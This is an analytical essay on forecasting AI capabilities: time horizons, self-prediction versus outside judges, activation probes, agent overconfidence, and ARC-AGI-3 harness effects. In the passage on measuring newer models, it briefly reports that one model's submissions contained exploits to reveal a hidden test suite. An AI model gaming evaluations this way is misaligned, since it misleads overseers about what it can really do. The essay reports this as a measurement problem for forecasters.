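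Of the researcher's four reasons, noisy data and crude factors seem the most likely to have mattered, and both are fixable. METR could time more people on the tasks with the largest residuals. If the new times moved those tasks closer to the curve, the old times were inaccurate. If the residuals stayed large, something other than length must make the tasks hard or easy, and better scales would be worth building to find out what. The researcher's best guess is that the most important factors are how similar the task is to what models have trained on and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps.

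### What a forecasting measure needs

Some researchers who work on forecasting have set out four requirements for a task attribute that can support predictions about future models. It should be measurable before any model can do the task, and interpretable, so that people can estimate it for work they care about. Its trend should be stable over time. Finally, it should be sufficient, meaning that it explains most of what makes a task hard:

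true difficulty = f(human time) + ε

Here f is some fixed function and ε is a small random error. If human time were enough to determine how hard a task is for AI, it would not matter which two-hour tasks a benchmark contained. A tidy programming exercise and a vague client request that each took a person two hours would be equally hard.

The price of a job meets some of these requirements but fails another. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of real freelance programming jobs and the amounts clients paid for them. Price is easy to understand and reasonably easy to estimate in advance, but it had little to do with how hard a job was for models. A forecaster who knew that models could do most $500 jobs would therefore have learned little about which other jobs they could do.

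Human time does better than that. It is interpretable, has had a fairly steady trend, and predicts success well across a wide range of task lengths. However, the researchers doubt that it is sufficient, and it is becoming harder to measure as tasks get longer. They worry most about fuzzy tasks, where the goal is unclear or a program cannot grade the result. Benchmarks contain few of these tasks because they are hard to build.

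Suppose half of all two-hour jobs in the real world are clean and half are fuzzy, and a target succeeds at 60% of the clean ones and 20% of the fuzzy ones, or 40% overall. On a benchmark whose two-hour tasks are 90% clean, it would succeed at 56%, which would put its 50% horizon above two hours when it should be below. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the horizon estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this bias.

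The GPT-5.4 analysis tested whether the time a task takes people is enough to predict success, by checking whether anything else about the task helps once its length is known. Taken at face value, the result favours human time. But the analysis covered only tasks that METR had chosen to be clean and easy to grade. Fuzziness can't explain much of the variation in a set with few fuzzy tasks, even if it matters a lot elsewhere.

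The researchers propose recording several attributes of each task instead of relying on time alone. These include what a solution would be worth to a buyer, how long the work takes in calendar time, how long a person needs with AI help, and how much information a person has to give the AI along the way. Forecasters could then see which attributes predict success, and look for a new one wherever the predictions fail.

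Using more attributes makes it harder for people to tell whether a benchmark is realistic. Most people have some idea of how many two-hour and two-day jobs their work contains and can compare a benchmark against that, but nobody has a similar intuition for a list of eight numbers. A forecast fitted to eight attributes may also be less robust than one fitted to a single attribute, especially with only a hundred tasks.

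If the researchers had to replace human time with one attribute, they would choose the combined cost of the people and AI needed to finish the task. A job that takes an engineer five hours at $80 an hour and uses $50 of model time would cost $450. With this measure, people could work with AI as they normally do, which would make it easier to recruit them for long tasks. It also covers projects that several people share, and it counts an expert's hour as more than a beginner's.

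A combined cost would change even if the task did not, because AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Adjusting past costs for lower prices would not be enough, since people also change how they work. Someone who gave an AI only the simplest parts of a job in 2026 may hand over most of it a year later. The researchers suggest keeping dated sets of tasks, such as one from the second quarter of 2026 and another from the first quarter of 2027, each with the costs people incurred at the time.

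## Whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models

Human time, rubric ratings and pairwise verdicts all describe a task without using the target model's internal state. That state may contain information that no outside judge can get. For example, it might differ between topics that were common in the target's training data and topics that were rare, and the target could use that difference to estimate its chances of success. If the target has such information, it should predict its own results better than an equally capable judge can, but if it only estimates how hard the task looks, the two should do about equally well.

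Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can predict their own success to some extent. Outside judges can also predict a model's success, so this finding does not show which of the two possibilities is correct.

### Swapping the predictor and the target

Cross-prediction can separate them. Researchers train model A to predict its own results, train model B on the same records of A's results, and compare how well the two predict A's results on new tasks. They then repeat the experiment with B as the target, because B might be better at predicting in general. The table shows invented AUROCs for three possible outcomes.

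| Predictor and target | Both only read the task | B is the better predictor | Each has private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predicts A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| B predicts A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| B predicts B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A predicts B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this design with models including GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Every model predicted itself more accurately than the other models predicted it. However, the models predicted what a model would answer, not whether the answer would be right.

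Later results on behaviour are mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell how random their own sampling settings were, and they did no better than guessing or than other models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model was stronger. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since *Looking Inward* used much larger models than the 8B experiment.

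Even if a model predicts its own behaviour clearly better than it predicts other models' behaviour, it might not have the same advantage in predicting success. A model can predict its own answer by starting to work it out, but predicting success also requires checking whether that answer is right. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will correctly predict that it will give that answer, but wrongly predict that it will succeed.

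### A direct test on success

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict their own correctness better than each other's. Each model learned from about 10,000 graded responses to MMLU questions, then predicted which of about 3,500 other questions the target model had answered correctly. In one condition the predictor received the target's response along with the question, and in the other it received only the question.

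When the predictors could see the response, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, as in the middle column of the invented table. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise wrong answers. When the predictors saw only the question, they did about equally well at predicting either model's results. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2%.

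The question-only condition is the one that matters for forecasting, but its accuracies are weak evidence. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that said "correct" every time would have been about as accurate. Two predictors that had learned nothing about individual questions would also match each other in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues saw similar patterns with other models and without training, but AUROC would be a better measure because a predictor can't raise it just by knowing the target's overall success rate.

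They also trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on results from eight models and compared it with Qwen3-8B predictors each trained on results from one target model. These predictors received the responses as input. The table gives their AUROCs on MMLU.

| Target | Trained on this target only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (itself) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
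| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Qwen3-8B did not predict itself notably better than it predicted other models, and it predicted itself better after also learning from seven others. This joint predictor had eight times as many graded responses to learn from, which may explain some of the improvement. But it also matched or beat the specialised predictors on two targets it had never seen. Much of what it learned must therefore apply to models in general.

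Including the target model's name improved predictions only a little. Xiao and colleagues trained a version of the predictor that was given the question, the chosen option and the target's name. When they removed the name, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%.

### Effort, ability and an outside rating

In the Xiao experiments, a self-prediction was a probability of success. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked whether other self-ratings predict success better. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks, ranging from periodic-table questions to competitive programming, and then rated each attempt from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals.

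Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. The best scale for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, although choosing the best scale after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Lack of variety limited the confidence ratings, since 37% were at the maximum of 10, compared with only 6% of effort ratings at the corresponding extreme.

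The best scale also depended on the kind of task. With all models pooled, effort had an AUROC of 0.77 on tasks that call for a procedure, such as debugging, compared with 0.68 for confidence. On factual questions, ability had 0.86, confidence 0.83 and effort only 0.68, perhaps because a model can misremember a date with little effort.

These ratings could come from private knowledge or from features of the task that anyone can see. To check, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve targets, rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a typical college graduate. They then measured how much adding a target's own rating improved a prediction that already used the Opus ratings. They used McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a regression that does no better than always predicting the average success rate and 1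 for a perfect one. The table shows the improvement, averaged over the twelve targets.

| The prediction already uses | Effort, standard tasks | Effort, hard tasks | Confidence, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt and response | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| Opus rating for a college graduate | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Opus rating for a typical model | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
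| Both Opus ratings | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that the self-ratings mostly remain statistically significant after this control, but how much the ratings add matters more to a forecaster. Controlling for Opus's rating for a typical model removes about nine tenths of what self-rated effort adds beyond text length, and more than four fifths of what self-rated confidence adds. Opus rated the questions without seeing a target's name or answer, whereas the targets rated themselves after answering.

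A strong outside judge can therefore provide most of the useful information in a self-rating, at least across this mixture of tasks. Within a single benchmark, where distinguishing easy question sets from hard ones doesn't help, the target's own rating might add relatively more. The control measures overlap, so it cannot show whether Opus or the target would predict better alone.

The effort ratings also point towards difficulty that the models share. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating, and the twelve rankings were very similar, with an agreement of 0.83 on standard tasks and 0.81 on hard ones, where 1 means identical. Agreement on confidence was just under 0.6. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. But this difference mostly reflects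 a model's overall ability, which a forecaster can learn from its existing scores.

The ratings models give themselves before answering are the closest equivalent to a judge's forecast. In another experiment on the hard tasks, models could decline a question after considering how they would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of questions right when it had to answer them all, and 39% of those it chose to answer after considering effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings were somewhat predictive of success, but it seldom declined the questions it would get wrong.

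### Reading a model's activations

A target model may contain information about its chances of success that its ratings do not express. While a model processes a question, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) read these activations after the model had processed the question but before it began its answer.

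Their predictor, called a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted the weights on questions where the target's success or failure was already known. They used a separate set of questions to choose which layer to read and which of the last few prompt positions to read it at. They compared the probe with predictors that used only the question's word frequencies or only its length. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three reasoning levels, answered each question by majority vote over five attempts, while the Qwen models answered once.

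| Target | Success rate | Activations | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The activation probe outperformed both text baselines for all five of these models, but not for every model in the study. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the question-length baseline scored 0.73 and the probe scored 0.68.

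Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the activations. This is plausible, because the activations are taken at the end of the prompt, and a model that then reasons for thousands of words can recover from a bad start. But the 0.64 average is shaky. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of them at high reasoning. If the benchmarks count equally, a third of the average depends on two failures. A small neural network reading the same activations scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the three reasoning levels, which is not a steady decline.

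The same study measured how much a problem's difficulty for humans differs from its difficulty for the target model, using about 4,000 competition problems with difficulties fitted from students' results. Probes predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the target's own success rate less well, with correlations of 0.64 for the two Qwen mathematics models and, for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high.

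Some of that gap is measurement error. Problem difficulty for students is measured on large numbers of test-takers, but GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from five attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts, and the problem then looks the same as one it never fails. These ties become more common as the model improves, and they lower the correlation that any predictor can reach.

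Other evidence from the study supports a real divergence between what is hard for the model and what is hard for students. As reasoning increased, the correlation between predicted difficulty for the target and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every reasoning level, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than difficulty for students did. The model wrote longer chains of thought on problems that students find hard, even when it solved those problems reliably. A forecaster who treats a long chain of thought as a sign of likely failure could therefore be measuring what is hard for students rather than for the model.

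The probe results do not show whether this information is available only to the model itself. Word frequencies capture little of a question's meaning, and a capable outside model would extract much more from the same text. Truong and colleagues also showed that one model's embeddings can help predict other models' results. A fairer test would fit one probe to the target's activations and another to those of an equally capable model, training both to predict the target's results. If the target's own activations still did better, and the advantage held when the two models swapped roles, they would contain information that an outside model lacks.

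### Average confidence over a whole task

A forecaster often wants to know how well a target model will do on a task overall, and errors on single questions may cancel out in an average. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested whether overall performance can be predicted, using 31 tables of data. In a typical task, a model reads one person's survey answers and gives the probability that the person has diabetes. The model's performance on a table is its AUROC over up to 1,000 rows.

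The simplest way to predict this AUROC was to describe the table to the model and ask how well it expected to do. GPT-4o's answers were somewhat related to its results, but the answers of the three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were unrelated to theirs. Averaging a model's stated confidence over the rows predicted the AUROC well for GPT-4o and much less well for the others. Since GPT-4o was also the best at the tasks, Ren and colleagues suggest that the ability to anticipate success grows with general capability, though four models are too few to establish this.

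The best signal was the spread of the probabilities a model gave across rows, which the model did not state. This spread explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC between tables and 27.0% of the variation in Llama's. A model that gives every patient about the same risk has probably found nothing in the data to tell them apart. Anyone with access to the target's answers can calculate the spread without knowing which answers are right, so it requires no introspection.

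GPT-4o-mini's AUROCs were more informative about Llama's than anything Llama produced itself, explaining 49.7% of their variation across the same tables. Computing AUROCs requires labelled data, unlike computing the spread, but this relationship shows how much of Llama's success depends on something the two models share. The difficulty of the data alone does not explain the relationship, because each model's scores were less closely related to those of a conventional predictor trained on the labels.

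GPT-4o's better self-estimates could likewise come from a better understanding of the tasks. Having GPT-4o predict Llama's results would help test this. If those predictions were about as accurate as its predictions for itself, private knowledge would not be needed to explain its self-estimates.

### Overconfidence in agents

An agent sees its own progress on a task, so it has more information for predicting its success than a model answering a single question. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether this information improves an agent's forecasts. Ten models worked on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after every call.

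The researchers expected the models' estimates to improve as they worked, but most models' estimates did not. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten could tell their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting point. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

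Agents can be badly overconfident even about finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports its largest gap for a Gemini model that predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration but did not remove the overconfidence.

A constant bias is easy to correct if the forecaster has some results. Subtracting about 2.5 logits from each of that model's forecasts would move their average from 77% (1.2 in logits) to roughly the actual rate of 22% (−1.3). A forecast of 90% would become 43%, and one of 60% would become 11%. This would correct the overall level of the forecasts but leave their ranking unchanged. A similar correction worked for Xiao and colleagues' joint predictor on an unfamiliar dataset, TriviaQA. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of that dataset's results cut its calibration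 error from 10.5 points to 3.1 and left the AUROC at 0.896.

Some models make part of this correction themselves when they see their results. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts, one after another, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

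Neither agent study shows whether agents have private knowledge, because a heavy bias could hide both good self-knowledge and good reading of the task. Barkan and colleagues' design could easily test this by having a second model read the agent's transcript up to each tool call and make the same forecast, then having the two models swap roles. If the agent had no advantage at any step, developers could use whichever model forecast best.

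### What an outside judge can use

The signals in these studies require different kinds of access to the target:

| Signal | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|
| A judge's rating of the task | The task, and its solution if there is one |
| The target's past success | Its results on other tasks |
| Other models' success on the same tasks | Their graded results |
| The target's rating before it answers | A short reply from the target for each task |
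| The spread of its answers, or its rating afterwards | The target's answers, but no answer key |
| Activations | The target's weights, and graded results to train a probe |

The first two are available to a team with a draft benchmark and no results on it, and the evidence suggests they account for most of what can be predicted. The judge's strength matters more than its relation to the target. If the target is available, asking for its own rating takes little effort, but the team should treat the reply as one more feature. It can add the rating to a formula fitted on older benchmarks and keep it only if it improves predictions there.

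Activations are much less practical for this team because the developers of most leading models do not release the weights, and the probes needed between 458 and 6,000 graded tasks to train on. A team with thousands of results from its own benchmark would no longer need a forecast for most purposes. Lugoloobi and colleagues also did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. The probes are more useful to a company that runs several open models and wants to send each new question to the cheapest one likely to solve it. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, routing questions this way matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning at about 70% lower cost.

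## From judged difficulty to forecasts of future models

The targets so far were all models that somebody could run. People planning for AI risks also want to know when a later model will be able to do a task that no current model can. A forecaster could try to predict this by asking a judge to estimate the task's difficulty, then placing that estimate on a scale that already includes tasks with known results. The forecaster would then extend the trend in models' ability along the scale to find the date when it reaches the task's difficulty.

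With human time as the scale, the calculation is short:

waiting time = D × log₂(L / h)

Here L is the judged length of the task, h is the best current model's 50% time horizon, and D is the doubling time for horizons. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed.

### A 16-hour task

Suppose the best horizon is 2 hours, the judge puts the task at 16 hours, and horizons double every four months. The horizon has to double three times to reach 16 hours, so a model should have an even chance of success in 12 months. If the task really takes people a third as long, the date comes about six months earlier, and if it takes them three times as long, about six months later. The shift is the same for a task of any length, because a threefold error is always 1.58 doublings.

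The doubling time is uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons on a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table gives the waiting time in months.

| Doubling time | Task really takes 5.3 hours | 16 hours, as judged | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 | 9 | 13 |
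| 4 months | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 131 days | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| 196 days | 9 | 19 | 30 |

For this task, the judge's error matters somewhat more than the choice of trend. At 131 days per doubling, a threefold error in the judged length, in either direction, gives a 14-month range of forecast dates, while the three fits differ by about 10 months for a true length of 16 hours. But the gap between the fits widens as tasks get longer, and it exceeds those 14 months once a task is about 15 times as long as the current horizon. For a task that takes a person a working month, the gap between the fastest and slowest fits is 22 months.

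Estimates of task length are often off by a factor of three. METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It models the errors with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.9, which shifts the forecast in the example by six months. Judges may do worse, since their estimates for the hardest WeirdML scores were eight times the author's own guesses. If the 16-hour estimate were too high by that much, the task would really take two hours, and the current model would already have an even chance of completing it.

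The forecaster may also care about a success rate higher than 50%. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a model's horizon must double another 2.3 times for it to succeed 80% of the time, which adds nine months.

### Where the trend starts and whether it holds

Errors in the current horizon matter as much as errors in the task's length, because both enter the formula in the same way. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. At four months per doubling, the two ends of that interval give forecast dates more than eight months apart. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

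The scale is also least certain for long tasks, where forecasters need it most. METR's January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had completion times from people. A forecaster who estimates that a new task would take 16 hours is therefore mostly comparing it with tasks whose times are also estimates.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure the horizons of newer models. METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) describes submissions from the model that contained exploits to reveal a hidden test suite. A forecaster's trend will start from a different point depending on whether such runs count as successes or failures.

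Changing the tasks also changed the trend. For models since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on METR's old task set and every 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Even a well-measured trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of compute spending. Early evidence pointed against a slowdown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that forecasts made a month earlier, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, already felt much too conservative. METR soon measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

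In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If horizons grew proportionally faster, the wait in the example would fall from 12 months to six. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, which most forecasters cannot see, and uses an index of easily checked tasks. Outsiders cannot verify the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

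Progress may be slower on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own internal tasks show an 80% horizon that grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Progress could be faster on checkable tasks and slower on messy ones, in which case a forecaster would need to know which kind of task the judge was rating.

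### Whether one trend applies to every task

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay that criticises METR's method, questions whether time can measure different kinds of difficulty on one scale. Claude Shannon needed about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen needed about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it is hard to see how Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as difficult.

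Defenders of the method reply that forecasters can extrapolate a trend without a theory that explains it. One of them points out that horizons grew at similar rates on METR's tidier and messier tasks, although models did worse on the messy ones. If this holds generally, a forecaster can use the same doubling time for messy work and start from a shorter horizon. For example, if models' horizons on messy work are a tenth as long as on METR's tasks, they will reach a given length on messy work about 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months if horizons double every four months.

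The shift could be much larger. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A hundredfold difference would add more than two years to the wait.

Some tasks may not follow the trend in any simple way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasters have no trend to extend when every model scores zero on a task.

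### Two-step forecasts made in 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested the projection step on past data before using it. Their preferred method first fits a straight line through the abilities of the best models over time. It then fits an S-shaped curve that converts ability into a benchmark score:

score = σ(e × ability + f)

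The constant f reflects how easy the benchmark is, and e sets how quickly scores rise with ability. They tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on a set of benchmarks.

To check the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the best scores among the later ones on six benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in points.

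| Ability measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The real forecasts use release date and Elo because these were public for almost all leading models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the table contains little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

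Early in 2025, they applied the method to three agent benchmarks. They made one forecast for a simple scaffold of their own and another for the best public scaffolds. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1 equals the expert baseline. It had no public results with optimised scaffolds.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Forecast date of a high score | 95% interval |
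|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still about the best published result the following January. The six-point error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest, and much smaller than the error from forecasting no progress beyond 62.2%, the score of the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it isn't comparable to leaderboard scores from a different scaffold.

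RE-Bench allows only a rough check. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon set and counts each run as a pass or a failure. Averaged over the five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 40% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 86% to 100% of its runs on each of the four tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score rather than a pass rate, but the jump suggests that progress was faster than their central date implied. It also shows how much a forecast for a particular month depends on which model comes out just before it.

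Pimpale and colleagues made these forecasts without a judge, estimating e and f from the results of models that had already attempted the benchmarks. For a benchmark without results, a judge would have to supply both numbers. The forecast for the simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified rises from 54% to 90% in two years, or about one logit a year. At that pace, if a judge rated a whole benchmark one logit too hard, the predicted date for reaching a given score would be about a year too late.

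### Targets newer than the judge

A judge learns what models can do from its training data, which end months before its release. The judge that Park and colleagues used was newer than both of its targets, so it could infer a good deal from a target's name. A judge can infer little from the name of a target released after its training data end, so it may rely on what it knows about older models and underestimate the target's performance.

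The problem remains when the prompt doesn't name a model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rate difficulty for a "typical" language model, in a prompt that gave no date. A model trained mostly on text about the systems of 2023 and 2024 may base its ratings on those systems.

A fair test would be to freeze a judge, wait for new models, and compare the judge's forecasts with the models' scores. A search of arXiv found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest paper is *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), which examines whether judges trained on weak models' answers can still assess those of stronger models. But those judges grade finished answers rather than estimate how hard questions are.

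In Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe experiment, several targets were newer than the judge, but each assessor was trained on its own target's results, so the experiment did not require predicting how able the newer models would be. The judge's age does not seem to explain the weaker predictions for reasoning models, since Llama-3.1-405B was also newer than the judge, GPT-4o, and was almost as predictable as GPT-4o itself.

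Ge and colleagues' data may allow a better test. If some of their agents use models released after the judge's training data ended, the researchers could fit the difficulty formula to older agents only and measure its accuracy on the newer ones. A drop in accuracy would show how fast judged difficulties go out of date.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how difficult such a forecast would have been. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

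The score compares how many actions a model and a person need. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns (1/10)², or 1%, for that level. It earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The table shows results on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test models from outside developers.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
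| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

("Harness" is another word for "scaffold.") We have no judge's forecast from March, but we can work out what the methods in this section would have predicted.

A forecast based on human completion time would have failed. Successful players took a median of 8.1 minutes per game, and METR had measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's curve, the model should have completed more than 90% of tasks that short. The strict scoring explains little of the gap. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a human, so a model that finished every level but used all its allowed actions would still have scored about 4%.

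A judge that knew current models well might have predicted the low score, but a forecaster using it would still have needed an estimate of the rate of progress. The score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, or 5.8 logits, in less than six months. At the SWE-bench forecast's rate of one logit a year, that rise would have taken almost six years. The comparison is loose because the ARC score is not a success rate, but no reasonable adjustment would eliminate the difference.

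The games' structure may explain the speed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it works out how a game functions, generally plays about as efficiently as a person. One new skill can then let a model solve many more levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that models might need many more actions than people even on games they solved. But with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If the people who designed the games misjudged this, a judge working from their descriptions would probably have misjudged it too.

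Scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness with the reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. A forecaster who predicted 60% in March and one who predicted 100% could both have claimed in September to be right. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the standard harness.

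Some evidence of this was available in March, when the foundation's paper reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. Much of the difficulty of that game therefore lay in the software around the model. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the harness also mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old moves. The developers of Strands Agents later claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness.

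A good judge could therefore have recognised in March that memory was a bottleneck and that scores might jump when someone removed it. The judge might also have identified the games that needed more than memory, but could not have predicted from the games alone when developers would fix the problem.

### Built to be hard, then trained for

The starting score was low partly by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts how each version was a response to progress on the previous one. Many benchmark teams similarly discard tasks that current models solve.

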